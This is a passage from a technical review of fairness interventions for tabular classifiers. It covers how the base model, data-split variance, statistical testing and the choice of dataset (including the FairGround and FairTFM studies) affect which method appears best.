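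The results for Correlation Tuning also suggest that a method can work equally well on very different models. It takes some people in the training data who are in the privileged group and had a good outcome, and changes their recorded group to the other one, until group and outcome are no longer correlated. If the lender's 200 applicants were the training data, it would relabel about 11 of the 40 group A members who would repay. Group A would then have 29 good outcomes among 89 people (about 33%), and group B would have 36 among 111 (about 32%).

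Without an intervention, the gap in true positive rates on Adult ranged from 0.19 to 0.28 across the six classifiers. The optimised version reduced it to between 0.01 and 0.04, which also removed most of the difference between base models. It improved fairness in 97.8% of the combinations of task, classifier and metric, compared with 92.2% for MirrorFair, the strongest of the five rivals. Like the privacy study, the paper pools all the classifiers when it compares methods, so its percentages cannot show whether MirrorFair wins on some of them.

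### Evidence that the order changes

The clearest reversal involves Correlation Remover, which removes only linear correlation with the sensitive attribute. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* tested it on Alabama income data with logistic regression, random forests and XGBoost as the base models. With sex as the sensitive attribute, XGBoost had much larger fairness gaps on the treated data than on the untreated data. The method was most effective with logistic regression, as Defrance and colleagues had expected. Someone relying on a benchmark of linear models could therefore choose Correlation Remover when doing nothing would be better.

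The harm may come from how the method changes the data. If men work 5.7 hours a week more than women on average, the method shifts the two groups' hours by amounts that differ by 5.7. Hours in the original table are whole numbers, so after the shift men's and women's values have different decimals. Logistic regression can only use the column's overall trend, which no longer differs by sex. A tree can isolate values between 37.2 and 37.4, and so identify who is a man. The evidence for the reversal comes from only one prediction task in one state, with three random seeds.

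Other pre-processing methods may be less sensitive to the base model. Friedler and colleagues found that Disparate Impact Remover had much the same effect on fairness with several classifiers. Reweighing leaves the columns unchanged, so it gives trees no new information about group membership. How well a ranking transfers between base models probably depends on the kind of change each method makes, and a test of one pre-processing method is weak evidence about another.

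Larger studies, such as Chen and colleagues' 2022 comparison, also suggest that the base model has an effect, but they do not isolate it. *FairSelect* (2026) tested interventions alone and in combination. Only a minority of single-method runs improved fairness, and many made no difference or widened the gaps between subgroups. The paper attributes the variation to how the method interacts with the model, the dataset and the sources of bias. When interventions fail more often than they work, even a small effect from changing the base model could change which one ranks first.

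### When a better model looks like a better method

Cruz and Hardt designed unprocessing because a better base model can make a method look better than it is, and Ţifrea and colleagues show this effect in their tests. They ran in-processing methods on a linear model and on a more complex one, either a neural network or boosted trees. They also added their correction to the scores of an untreated complex model. The correction did about as well as in-processing on the same complex model, and both did better than in-processing on the linear model, so the advantage came from the model, not the type of intervention.

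Convention strongly influences which base models researchers choose. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* uses logistic regression, a random forest, a support vector machine and a neural network because earlier fairness studies often used them. It omits boosted trees, which usually outperform all four on tabular data. The omission probably does not affect its main conclusion, since stronger base models would be more likely to widen the lead of conventional methods over language models. *Does Predictive Fairness Imply Recourse Fairness?* (2026) studies what people can do to overturn a refusal. It pairs each of three pre-processing methods with boosted trees, logistic regression and a forest of 100 trees, so a reader can separate the effect of the model from the effect of the method.

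Tuning only the new method raises the same problem within a single type of model. In tests on images, *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) found that most fairness methods did not significantly outperform carefully tuned ordinary training when judged on both fairness and accuracy. The choice of optimiser (the procedure that adjusts a network's weights) and its step size affected both. Image models respond to different settings from decision trees, so the result may not carry over to tabular data, although Schelter and colleagues' tuning experiment on German Credit points the same way.

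### How much room the data leaves

The choice of base model matters less if the best methods have already reached the limit of what the data allows. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2023) tried to measure that limit in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Discrimination*. They divide unfairness into two parts. Aleatoric discrimination comes from the data. If the columns contain less information about one group, for instance, no classifier can treat the groups equally without losing accuracy. Epistemic discrimination comes from the choice of model and training method, and is the difference between what a trained classifier achieves and the best any classifier could achieve on the same data. A weak base model adds only to the epistemic part.

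To separate the two, Wang and colleagues needed the highest accuracy that any classifier could reach at each level of fairness. Searching through every possible classifier is impossible, but the accuracy and the group-fairness metrics depend only on how often the classifier accepts people in each combination of group and true outcome. For the lender, 20% of all applicants are members of group A who would repay, 30% are members of group A who would not, and the corresponding shares for group B are 12.5% and 37.5%. The classifier makes the correct decision for 60%, 90%, 48% and 92% of these people, so its accuracy is

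0.20 × 0.60 + 0.30 × 0.90 + 0.125 × 0.48 + 0.375 × 0.92 = 0.795

A program can therefore search for the best four rates instead of searching through classifiers. Most sets of rates can't be achieved, however. Rates of 100% would be perfect, but the lender's columns may not contain enough information to achieve them. Wang and colleagues used the statistician David Blackwell's theorem from the early 1950s about when one source of information can do everything that another can. The theorem gives a series of conditions that any achievable set of rates must meet. Their program adds the conditions one at a time, always choosing the one that the current solution violates most. Since it stops after a limited number of conditions, it gives an upper bound on the true limit. Without these conditions, the best accuracy came out close to 100% at every level of fairness, so the conditions provide most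 of the useful information.

Agarwal and colleagues' reductions method and FairProjection were the strongest interventions on Adult, COMPAS, German Credit and a set of US school records, and both came close to the bound. Wang and colleagues conclude that new methods which only aim for more accuracy at a given level of fairness will bring diminishing returns on such datasets. On this view, a benchmark on Adult or COMPAS cannot show a large difference between good methods, because none is possible.

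Their experiment shows only that the methods can reach the limit for people in the training data. To avoid errors in estimating the limit, they trained the classifiers on the entire dataset and drew the test sets from the same rows. The experiment therefore doesn't show how close the methods come with new people, where base models differ most. The limit also applies only to the columns the classifier receives. For Adult these were six, with age in 12 bands and weekly hours in 14, so a model with all the columns might exceed it.

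The base models were also unusual. Wang and colleagues used random forests of 15 trees for Adult, 17 for COMPAS and 100 for German Credit. They also trained every tree in the Adult forest on the same rows, instead of giving each a random resample, so the trees had fewer ways to differ. Small forests average out fewer of their trees' mistakes, which would normally make them weak baselines on new data, but this weakness may not show here because the forests had already seen the test rows. Wang and colleagues also ran the two strongest interventions on a classifier close to the best possible one, which is better evidence that the methods can reach the limit.

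In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues deleted 10% of the entries for men in Adult and for white defendants in COMPAS, and between 10% and 70% of the entries for women and black defendants. They then filled each gap with the column's most common value. As they deleted more data for women and black defendants, both the accuracy limit and the accuracy of the reductions method fell. Requiring equal error rates limits the classifier's performance on the better-recorded group to what it can also achieve on the other, so poor records for one group make the fair classifier worse for both. Collecting the missing data would help more here than a better base model or intervention.

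### Foundation models as the base model

Standard interventions do not transfer easily to foundation models, because many work by changing how a model trains on the dataset at hand, and foundation models don't train on it. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* therefore presents FairTFM, which builds the fairness requirement into pretraining on artificial tables.

Training uses 300,000 artificial tables, each with 150 rows and six columns, and treats one randomly chosen column in each table as the sensitive attribute. One output of the network predicts the outcome and another predicts the sensitive attribute. Training improves both predictions, but it also pushes the rest of the network to make the attribute harder to predict, so the network's internal representation of each person carries less information about it. A weight λ controls the strength of this push. Users of the finished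 model mark the sensitive column in the labelled rows, but the model does not need that column for new people.

The 120 census tasks gave these averages:

| Model | Accuracy | Demographic parity difference | Equalized odds difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2.5, no intervention | 77.0% | 0.121 | 0.145 |
| XGBoost, no intervention | 74.4% | 0.116 | 0.144 |
| FairTFM, λ = 0.7 | 72.9% | 0.077 | 0.098 |
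| FairTFM, λ = 10 | 71.1% | 0.063 | 0.076 |
| FairTFM, λ = 25 | 68.8% | 0.059 | 0.072 |
| FairPFN | 69.0% | 0.043 | 0.078 |

The paper summarizes the gain as 32% to 75% better fairness than the strongest foundation model, with 2% to 11% lower accuracy. The two ranges have different baselines. The 2% loss is relative to XGBoost. Relative to TabPFNv2.5, the strongest foundation model in the paper's comparison, the loss is 5% to 11%.

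FairPFN, an earlier foundation model, was the only model compared with FairTFM on the 120 tasks that had a fairness intervention. It targets causal fairness, meaning that a person's outcome would have been the same if they had belonged to another group. FairPFN has the smallest parity difference in the table, although it was not trained to reduce that measure. The main results therefore show that FairTFM has smaller gaps than models without a fairness intervention, which is a low standard.

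The researchers also ran a smaller, fairer comparison. They applied exponentiated gradient, a version of the reductions method, to logistic regression, random forests and XGBoost, and predicted incomes in Alabama, taking each of the three sensitive attributes in turn. FairTFM was competitive when the attribute was sex or race. When it was age, the conventional models had better trade-offs between accuracy and the gaps in error rates.

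On 12 tasks from six older fairness benchmarks, FairTFM's relevant gaps were 20% to 33% smaller at λ = 0.7, and 79% to 82% smaller at λ = 25, than those of the conventional models under exponentiated gradient. FairTFM also ranked people much better, reaching 80.3% on ABCFair's ranking measure at λ = 0.7, the same as XGBoost without the intervention, while XGBoost with exponentiated gradient reached about 70%. Exponentiated gradient's random choices lose much of the ranking information, so this advantage matters mainly to users who need scores.

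Another test suggests that much of FairTFM's lower accuracy comes from its base model rather than the fairness requirement. FairTFM uses a small network, nanoTabPFN, so that the researchers could study the effect of the fairness training in isolation. They trained an ordinary nanoTabPFN on the same artificial tables and compared the two on ten tasks. At λ = 0.7, FairTFM had almost the same accuracy as the ordinary network and consistently smaller gaps. At λ = 25, it was clearly less accurate. FairTFM's shortfall of about four points against TabPFNv2.5 at λ = 0.7 may therefore be mostly due to its smaller network. The researchers expect the same training to work better on a larger network, but they have not tested this.

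The missing comparison is between FairTFM and TabPFNv2.5 or TabICLv2 with adjusted thresholds. Both models produce scores, so their thresholds could be adjusted without retraining, and Cruz and Hardt's results suggest starting from the most accurate model available. To match FairTFM at λ = 0.7, adjusting thresholds would have to cut the equalized odds difference from 0.145 to 0.098 while reducing accuracy by less than about four points. Adjusting thresholds reduced accuracy by much less than that in ABCFair's health insurance test, though on a different model and metric. The comparison would also need to account for FairTFM's advantage of not using the person's group at decision time. Xian and Zhao's version of threshold adjustment would remove that advantage because it predicts the group from the other columns.

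## Whether results hold under a new data split or random seed

The differences between base models, and between interventions, are often only a few percentage points. Splitting the same dataset with a different random seed can change a measured fairness gap by more than that, so one method may beat another by chance.

### The error in a single measurement

A typical test set from German Credit holds 300 of the 1,000 borrowers, about 90 of them bad risks. Suppose the classifier's job is to find those 90, and 30 of them belong to one group and 60 to the other. If its true positive rate is about 0.6 in both groups, the standard error of the gap, meaning the typical size of the chance error, is

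√(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 30 + 0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 60) ≈ 0.11

A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, so a measured gap of 0.15 is compatible with a true gap anywhere from about −0.06 to 0.36. If an intervention cuts the measured gap from 0.15 to 0.10 on this test set, the improvement is less than half the standard error of either number.

The error shrinks with the square root of the number of people, so a test set of 30,000 with the same proportions would reduce it to 0.011. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, explain how to calculate beforehand how many people each group needs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 0.05 in this example, a researcher would need roughly 1,130 people whose true label is positive in the smaller group and 2,260 in the larger, which requires a test set of about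 11,000.

Noise also makes classifiers look less fair than they are. Most benchmarks report the absolute size of the gap, so errors in opposite directions do not cancel when results are averaged. If the true gap were zero and the standard error 0.11, the reported gap would average about 0.09.

The disparate impact ratio has similar errors. *Confidence Intervals for Testing Disparate Impact in Fair Learning* (2018) gives a formula for its confidence interval, as an alternative to averaging over several samples. The lender in the first section has 200 applicants and a ratio of 0.60, with a 95% interval from about 0.29 to 0.91, so we can't be confident that its true ratio is below the four-fifths threshold.

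### One hundred splits of nine datasets

Agrawal and colleagues measured how much the results of real interventions vary from split to split. They ran ten-fold cross-validation ten times on each of nine datasets, dividing the data differently each time. This gave 100 splits per dataset, ten times as many as Friedler and colleagues had used.

The base model was a random forest with default settings. The three interventions were reweighing, equalized odds post-processing and NLinProg, their own post-processing method. NLinProg calculates how often to flip each kind of decision in each group and can aim at any group-fairness criterion. They scored each dataset on one criterion.

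| Dataset | Groups compared by | What should be equal across groups |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | Sex | Positive predictive value |
| Loan Defaults | Sex | False omission rate |
| Framingham Heart Study | Sex | False omission rate |
| MEPS | Race | False omission rate |
| German Credit | Marital status | False omission rate |
| Bank Marketing | Gender, according to the paper | False omission rate |
| COMPAS | Race | False positive rate |
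| Communities and Crime | Race | False positive rate |
| Student Performance | Sex | False negative rate |

The treated forest was compared with the untreated one on each split, using the ratio between the two groups' rates. No method reached parity on the first four datasets in the table. On nearly all nine datasets, results varied widely, and in many runs the treated forest was less fair than the untreated one. Some treatments, such as NLinProg on Adult and equalized odds post-processing on COMPAS, had almost no effect. Accuracy usually fell, sometimes severely. The uncertainty in the fairness measure was usually about ten times that in accuracy, so a paper could establish which method is more accurate but not which is fairer.

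To rule out programming errors, they wrote their own versions of the methods and saw the same behaviour with AI Fairness 360 and Aequitas.

The failures on the first four datasets are weaker evidence against the interventions than they seem. Reweighing targets demographic parity and the post-processing method targets equalized odds, but the scores on those datasets measured positive predictive value or false omission rate. By Chouldechova's formula, equalizing error rates can push predictive values further apart when base rates differ. Only NLinProg targeted the criterion in the table. Bank Marketing also has no gender column, so it is unclear which groups are compared in its row.

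The test sets were also small, each with only 10% of the rows, or 100 borrowers for German Credit. If fairness fell in a run, the cause may therefore be an unlucky test set, an unlucky training set or a harmful intervention, and the scatter alone isn't enough to tell which. The default settings may have increased the scatter, because Schelter and colleagues found that tuning often reduced variation between splits.

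### Why small groups matter so much

Agrawal and colleagues explain the scatter with a theorem about a score that combines error and unfairness:

score = w × error + (1 − w) × gap

The score on a sample of people differs by chance from its true value in the whole population, and the theorem gives the variance of that difference (the square of its standard error) for large samples. If the gap is a simple difference between two groups' rates, its contribution to the variance is

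(1 − w)² × (σ²_A ÷ share of A + σ²_B ÷ share of B) ÷ number of people

Here σ² is the variance of the individual results behind a group's rate. For a rate of 0.6, the variance is 0.24. "Share of A" is group A's share of the data. Agrawal and colleagues call this the group's base rate, a term that elsewhere means the proportion of a group who are truly positive.

Because the formula divides by each group's share of the data, the standard error grows when one group is rare. When two groups are equal in size and both rates are 0.6, the bracket is 0.96. When one group is instead 5% of the data, the bracket is about 5.05, so the standard error is 2.3 times as large for the same total number of people. The gap term is also larger when w is small, so the score becomes noisier as fairness gets more weight. Agrawal and colleagues tested the effect of group size on 20,000 artificial records and found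 that the fairness measure varied more across 100 splits as one group became rarer.

They describe the result as a trade-off between bias and variance. A fairness constraint reduces a systematic difference between groups, but it relies on a noisy estimate of that difference, so the outcome varies more from sample to sample. The theorem covers only the measurement of a fixed classifier. Training on a noisier score plausibly also produces less reliable classifiers, since training selects whichever classifier scores best on the sample, but the theorem does not prove this.

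### Why a weaker correction can work better

If the estimate of the gap is noisy, correcting all of it may be a mistake. Suppose the training data show a gap of 0.12 but the true gap is 0.08. A full correction overshoots and leaves a gap of 0.04 in the other direction, while a half-strength correction leaves 0.02. Had the true gap been 0.16, the full correction would have done better, leaving 0.04 against 0.10. If a correction removes a fixed proportion of the measured gap, the proportion that leaves the smallest squared gap on average is

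true gap² ÷ (true gap² + standard error²)

If the true gap is 0.12 and its estimate has a standard error of 0.11, the best proportion of the estimated gap to correct is 54%. With a standard error of 0.01 it is 99%, so partial correction matters mainly on small datasets.

Agrawal and colleagues tried this idea, which they call partial debiasing. For reweighing, they moved each weight only part of the way from 1 to its full value. At half strength, a positive member of group B in the lender example would get a weight of 1.15 instead of 1.3. For the post-processing methods, they scaled down the probability of flipping a decision. Partial treatment gave fairer classifiers in 12 of the 27 combinations of dataset and method.

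Some of those 12 may have a simpler explanation, since a harmful intervention will always look better when applied weakly than at full strength. In a follow-up on Adult, they applied the three methods at increasing strength to a logistic regression model and scored it on positive predictive value. Reweighing barely changed anything. Equalized odds post-processing steadily worsened both fairness and accuracy, which they expected because it targets a different criterion. NLinProg, which did target the right criterion, improved fairness but lost accuracy as its strength increased.

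### Whether retrained models agree about a person

An unstable model also affects individuals, even when the group averages look steady. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, measured how often the decision about one person depends on which rows are in the training set. They held back a test set, trained 101 models, each on a sample drawn with replacement from the remaining rows, and used every model to classify the same test people. They repeated this on ten splits.

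Their measure, self-consistency, is the probability that two of the models agree about a person:

self-consistency = 1 − 2 × (models that predict yes) × (models that predict no) ÷ (101 × 100)

If all 101 models agree, the value is 1. If they divide 87 to 14, it is 0.76, and if they divide 51 to 50, it is 0.50, so the person's outcome is effectively a coin toss. The measure does not depend on whether the prediction is correct, so all 101 models can agree and be wrong.

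With random forests on COMPAS, about half of the defendants had a self-consistency below 0.7, and nearly a quarter had one close to 0.5. The next table gives the share of people in the test set with a self-consistency below 0.75 for two simpler models.

| Dataset | Groups | Logistic regression | Single decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Non-white, white | 23.2%, 22.1% | 62.3%, 64.2% |
| German Credit | Women, men | 20.8%, 21.2% | 65.2%, 65.2% |
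| Credit Card Default | Women, men | 2.1%, 2.5% | 56.7%, 59.9% |
| Adult | Women, men | 1.8%, 4.4% | 18.2%, 37.7% |

Logistic regression was unstable on the two small datasets and steady on the two large ones. Single trees were unstable even with the 30,000 rows of Credit Card Default. On most datasets the two groups suffered about equally, but on Adult the trees were twice as arbitrary for men. (The German Credit groups have the usual problem that nobody can recover the borrowers' sex.)

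### What happens to the gap when the models vote

Cooper and colleagues then reduced the variation by taking a vote among the 101 models, and made no prediction for anyone whose self-consistency was below 0.75. A second version, which they call super-ensembling, first replaces each of the 101 models with a vote among several dozen models. These votes agree with each other more often, so fewer people go without a prediction.

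"Arbitrariness and Social Prediction: The Confounding Role of Variance in Fair Classification" reports that nearly every benchmark was close to fair after accounting for variance, before any fairness intervention. On COMPAS, it finds a gap in false positive rates of 1.8 to 3 percentage points, far below what most papers find. It concludes that much of the unfairness in published baselines comes from choosing among a handful of unstable models.

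Cooper and colleagues' tables do not support that conclusion. For non-white defendants under logistic regression, the false positive rate is 14.7% and the false negative rate is 18.3%. The error rate is exactly their sum, 33.0%, which is possible only if both rates are shares of everyone in the group. The usual false positive rate, which Cooper and colleagues also define in their text, is a share of only the truly negative people. Recalculating from the same tables with the usual denominators gives much larger gaps.

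| Logistic regression on COMPAS, gap between non-white and white defendants | Single models | Vote | Super-ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate, as reported | 2.1 points | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| False positive rate, usual definition | 8 | 9 | 7 |
| False negative rate, as reported | 2.4 | 4.0 | 2.8 |
| False negative rate, usual definition | 16 | 21 | 18 |
| Selection rate | 14.5 | 18.7 | 15.6 |
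| Share of people with no prediction | 0% | about 23% | about 4% |

Voting did not remove the gaps, and it increased the demographic parity difference. For random forests, the difference rose from 13.0 points to 24.3 with a simple vote and to 18.6 with super-ensembling.

The same correction reverses a result on Adult. As reported, logistic regression has a lower false negative rate for women (5.5%) than for men (12.2%). With the usual denominator, it misses about 48% of high-earning women and 38% of high-earning men. The discrepancy persists in a larger dataset of 244,107 New York mortgage applications, where the reported gap in false positive rates between Hispanic and other applicants is 0.8 points and the recalculated gap is about 14 points.

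Group error rates can change with the sample or split of the data. Cooper and colleagues trained 1,010 random forests on COMPAS, using the same procedure but different samples. In the most extreme cases, the error rate was 9 points higher for non-white defendants in one forest and 7 points higher for white defendants in another. A researcher who trained only one forest could have reported a bias in either direction. Across ten splits, the standard deviation of women's error rate under logistic regression was 6.9 points on German Credit and 0.5 points on Credit Card Default.

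Voting among models can also widen the gap between groups. *The Disparate Benefits of Deep Ensembles* (2024) reports that adding neural networks to a vote raised accuracy but often helped the already advantaged group most, which reduced group fairness. The paper attributes this to the networks disagreeing more about some groups than others. Abstaining has a different drawback, because someone still has to decide about the people left out. On Adult, the random forests were wrong about nearly 40% of them, compared with 17% of everyone.

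### Repeated splits, repeated seeds and bootstrap intervals

Benchmark results can change with the choice of training rows, the choice of test rows and the seed, the starting value that determines the random numbers a training algorithm uses. Common benchmark designs differ in which of these they vary.

| Design | What changes between measurements | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| One split, bootstrap interval | The people in the test set | Training rows and seed |
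| One split, several seeds | The algorithm's random numbers | Training and test rows |
| Many random splits | Test rows, training rows and often the seed | How few people the whole dataset contains |

A bootstrap interval comes from a single trained model. The researcher draws 300 people with replacement from the 300 in the test set, recalculates the gap, repeats this perhaps 1,000 times, and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. This takes little computation because nobody retrains the model. The interval describes that one model well if the groups are large. But if a group has only five truly positive people and the model accepts all five, every resample gives a true positive rate of 1.0, and the method finds no uncertainty in that rate. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* warns that bootstrap intervals are unreliable for extremely small samples, and that ignoring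 sampling error leads researchers to raise false alarms and to miss small, real gaps in large groups.

The bootstrap also doesn't measure how much results would change if the researcher trained the model again. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026), researchers adapted a speech model six times, changing only the seed. For Black speakers, the group the model served worst, results varied 2.7 times as much across the six runs as a single run's bootstrap interval would suggest.

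Seeds can matter far less for the usual tabular models, which are much smaller than speech models. *Fairness Theatre* (2026) reran a post-processing method with 20 seeds on about 42,000 people, using logistic regression. For sex and residency, every group's results were the same in all 20 runs. For age, the number of changed predictions was 86 in 19 runs and 87 in the other. The data stayed fixed, so this shows only that the training algorithm was stable. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) found that seed effects were small compared with the differences between methods on every dataset except Communities and Crime, which had 400 test rows.

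Software engineering researchers mostly use repeated splits. Chen, Li and colleagues call a split of 70% training and 30% test data common practice. They repeat it 20 times and report averages, as does *Fairness Is Not Just Ethical*. Repeated splits are a better guide to how a method usually performs than any single split, and they show which methods' results vary widely.

The 20 results are not independent, however. On German Credit, 20 test sets of 300 contain 6,000 entries drawn from only 1,000 borrowers. Dividing the standard error of 0.11 by √20 suggests an error of about 0.02 in the average gap, but even a test on all 1,000 borrowers, 300 of them bad risks, would have a standard error of 0.06. The 0.02 measures how precisely the researcher knows the method's average on these borrowers, and it shrinks with more repeats, so with enough of them almost any difference becomes statistically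 significant. Someone planning to lend to new borrowers needs the 0.06.

The usual significance test also ignores which results share a split. In *Fairness Is Not Just Ethical*, the run number sets the seed for the split, so run 7 of every method can use the same training and test sets. The paper applies the Mann–Whitney U-test, which treats one method's 20 results and another's as two unrelated samples. Suppose a method lowers the gap by 0.02 in every run, while the gap varies by 0.10 between splits. The two sets of results overlap almost completely, so the test may miss the improvement. A test on the run-by-run differences, such as the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, would detect it.

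The paper also requires a large effect, measured by Cliff's δ. This compares every run of one method with every run of the other, 400 pairs in all, and subtracts the share of pairs that one method wins from the share that the other wins. The threshold of 0.428 means winning about 71% of pairs. It guards against differences that are statistically significant but tiny, but it too ignores which runs share a split.

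### Numbers copied from another paper's table

Authors sometimes save computation by copying a competing method's results from its original paper. If the two papers used different splits, chance errors from both affect the comparison. In the German Credit example, the difference between two independently measured gaps has a standard error of √2 × 0.11, or about 0.15, three times the 0.05 improvement the author hopes to show.

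Systematic differences between test sets can be larger still. In *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet*, the prompting methods' demographic parity difference on Adult was 138% larger on average on random test sets than on balanced ones, and the gap in true positive rates was 50% larger. A method whose results were copied from a paper with balanced test sets would therefore seem much fairer than an equally good one tested on random sets. The random sets held 512 people, of whom only about 20 would be women with high incomes, so even results from two random sets would differ considerably. Differences in data preparation also make results harder to compare.

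Running both methods on the same split removes much of this error, because a difficult test set is difficult for both. Only the people whom the methods treat differently then affect the comparison. Suppose that, in the German Credit example, a new method rejects three of the 60 truly positive people in the larger group whom the old method accepted, and treats the rest the same. This narrows the gap by 0.05, and the standard error of that change is about 0.03, instead of 0.15 for copied numbers. If the new method instead rejects nine people whom the old one accepted and accepts six whom it rejected, the gap changes by the same 0.05, but the standard error is 0.06. An intervention that retrains the model usually changes many decisions in both directions, so using the same split helps it less than it helps a small adjustment to thresholds.

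A single shared split can happen to favor one method, so a paired comparison also needs several splits. To let later papers pair their results with earlier ones, authors would have to publish the rows in each split, the result of every run and the seeds, including those for tools such as Fairlearn's threshold adjuster that draw random numbers when they make decisions. An average over 20 runs, even with its standard deviation, does not let anyone else compare the runs one by one.

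## Whether results hold on other datasets

A method's results can change more on a new dataset than on a new split of the same dataset, because a new split only draws different people from the same records, while a new dataset also changes the population, the columns, the outcome and how the data were collected. Anyone who applies an intervention to their own loan or hiring records needs to know whether a method that did well on Adult, COMPAS and German Credit will do well there too.

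Early comparisons suggested that results may not hold on other datasets. In 2020, *Metrics and methods for a systematic comparison of fairness-aware machine learning algorithms* compared 28 modelling pipelines and found that the results depended on how unfair the data were to begin with and how the columns were correlated. *Different Horses for Different Courses* (2024) found trends that differed between datasets and no intervention that did best on all of them.

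### FairGround

The widest test so far comes from Simson and colleagues, who released the FairGround corpus in October 2025 and ran an experiment on all 44 of its datasets. Friedler and colleagues had used five datasets, and Agrawal and colleagues had used nine. The FairGround datasets range in size from the 118 rows of Ricci to more than three million census records.

The corpus has 44 datasets, but they come from only 22 sources, three of which are artificial. Simson and colleagues count each published version of a dataset separately, which avoids confusion over names but inflates the total. The 44 include four Bank Marketing files, four versions of German Credit, three of COMPAS, three of MEPS and ten built from the folktables census tasks. Nearly 60% of the datasets come from the United States, which also limits their variety.

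Most datasets record more than one sensitive attribute. Simson and colleagues tested each attribute alone and, in datasets with fewer than four, also tested each pair combined, which gave 136 scenarios. They converted every column to numbers and reduced every sensitive attribute to two groups, the majority and everyone else, because some of the methods accept only numbers and only two groups.

They tested seven interventions:

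- **Pre-processing:** Learned Fair Representations and Disparate Impact Remover.
- **In-processing:** adversarial debiasing, grid search, the Meta-Algorithm (which can target several fairness criteria) and GerryFair (which limits unfairness across many overlapping subgroups).
- **Post-processing:** group-specific thresholds.

The experiment did not include reweighing, the pre-processing method with the best record in other comparisons. With an ordinary logistic regression baseline and five random seeds, each with its own split, it produced 8 × 136 × 5 = 5,440 models.

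Simson and colleagues scored each intervention by its difference from the baseline on the same scenario and seed. If logistic regression left a gap of 0.15 and the intervention left 0.09, the score would be −0.06. Many of these differences were 0.01 or less in size, so the intervention had almost no effect. One likely reason is that some datasets have little disparity to remove. Fourteen of the 44 are versions of datasets that Han and colleagues advise against using for fairness tests. Larger gains in fairness usually came with a loss of accuracy.

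Learned Fair Representations, grid search and adversarial debiasing tended to rank well, but their positions varied considerably between scenarios, and no method consistently came first. Adversarial debiasing often improved fairness with a large loss of accuracy.

Some methods also failed to produce a usable model. Learned Fair Representations sometimes did not converge or gave everyone the same label, and other runs exceeded the time limit, which was five hours in the final attempt. If a method fails on the hardest datasets and is ranked only on its successful runs, it looks better than it is.

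Three features of the experiment limit what it shows about the methods themselves:

- The pre-processing and post-processing methods used only logistic regression as the base model, while adversarial debiasing trains a neural network. Its difference from the baseline therefore combines the effect of the intervention with the effect of changing the model.
- The measure labelled "equalized odds difference" covers only the gap in true positive rates.
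- The text describes the post-processing method as group-specific thresholds, but one table of results calls it Calibrated Equalized Odds, which is a different method.

Simson and colleagues describe the results as illustrations of what the corpus makes possible, not as a definitive benchmark.

### Dataset properties that predict success

If no method wins everywhere, it would help to know in advance where each one works. Simson and colleagues computed 27 properties of the datasets, such as the number of rows, the share of missing values and the difference in base rates between groups. For each intervention, they trained a random forest to predict its results in a scenario from these properties alone. The forests accounted for a substantial part of the variation in results.

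The property that mattered for every method was how well the other columns predict the sensitive attribute. Simson and colleagues measured this by training a random forest to predict each person's group and calculating its AUC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. ABCFair used the same ranking measure for risk scores, but applied it to the two outcomes instead of the two groups.

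There is a mathematical reason to expect this property to matter. If the other columns contained no information about group, any classifier that used only those columns would select both groups at the same rate, and there would be no parity gap to close. More generally, for a classifier that does not receive the sensitive attribute,

demographic parity difference ≤ 2 × AUC − 1

AUC here means the AUC of the best possible predictor of group. The limit on the parity difference holds because a classifier's decisions can serve as a guess about each person's group, and the gap in selection rates measures how much better than chance that guess is. The parity difference cannot exceed 0.10 when the AUC is 0.55, but it can reach 0.80 when the AUC is 0.9. A random forest only estimates the best AUC, so the true limit may be somewhat higher.

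*Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* tested how well XGBoost could predict people's sex, race or age group from income records from Alabama. The average AUC was 0.783 using the raw columns and 0.542 using the internal representation of FairTFM at its strongest setting. If no model could predict these attributes better, the limit on the parity difference would fall from 0.57 with the raw columns to 0.08 with the representation.

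Differences in base rates mattered a great deal for some methods and very little for others. For adversarial debiasing, the most important properties included the shares of yes/no and whole-number columns, which may have more to do with neural networks than with fairness. Importance scores also don't show the direction of a property's effect. A practitioner who measures an AUC of 0.9 on their own data learns that the choice of method probably matters, but not which method to choose.

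In *Navigating Ensemble Configurations for Algorithmic Fairness*, Feffer, Hirzel and colleagues (2022) tried to give more direct advice. They tested eight interventions on 13 datasets and drew a chart of three recommended configurations for each goal, depending on a dataset's size and its initial disparate impact ratio. To check the chart, they redrew it 13 times, leaving out a different dataset each time.

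Leaving out the Adult or COMPAS dataset changed none of the recommendations. Leaving out German Credit replaced all three recommendations for every goal checked, and leaving out Bank Marketing replaced all three for the disparate impact ratio.

The difference arises because the chart includes only configurations that did well on both fairness and F1 score. German Credit and Bank Marketing start with disparate impact ratios of 0.75 and 0.84, close to the four-fifths threshold, and their sensitive attributes are weak predictors of the outcome. Many configurations therefore do well on them and enter the chart. Adult starts at 0.28, so few configurations do well on it. So advice drawn from many datasets can depend mostly on the easy ones, including one as flawed as German Credit.

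### Small collections and the usual three datasets

Few researchers can run every method on 136 scenarios, so Simson and colleagues also built smaller collections, looking for scenarios across which the interventions behave differently. If three methods finish in the order A, B, C in one scenario and C, B, A in another, the rank correlation between the two scenarios is −1. Testing on both is more informative than testing on two scenarios that give the same order.

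Their procedure starts with the scenario whose results have the lowest average correlation with all the others. It then repeatedly adds the scenario with the lowest average correlation with those already chosen, using each dataset only once. It stops either at five scenarios or when no remaining scenario has a negative average correlation with those chosen, which happened at 22 scenarios.

The first five are public health insurance by race, heart disease by sex, US mortgage applications by sex and race, New York police stops by sex, race and age, and employment by race. None comes from the usual three datasets. The collection of 22 includes three versions each of COMPAS and German Credit but leaves out Adult. Because the procedure counts each version as a separate dataset, the 22 scenarios come from only 12 sources.

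The procedure may also select datasets for their noise rather than for any real variety they add. If chance determines most of the results on a small dataset, they will not correlate with results on other datasets, and the procedure will tend to select it. The second dataset it selected, on heart disease, has 303 rows.

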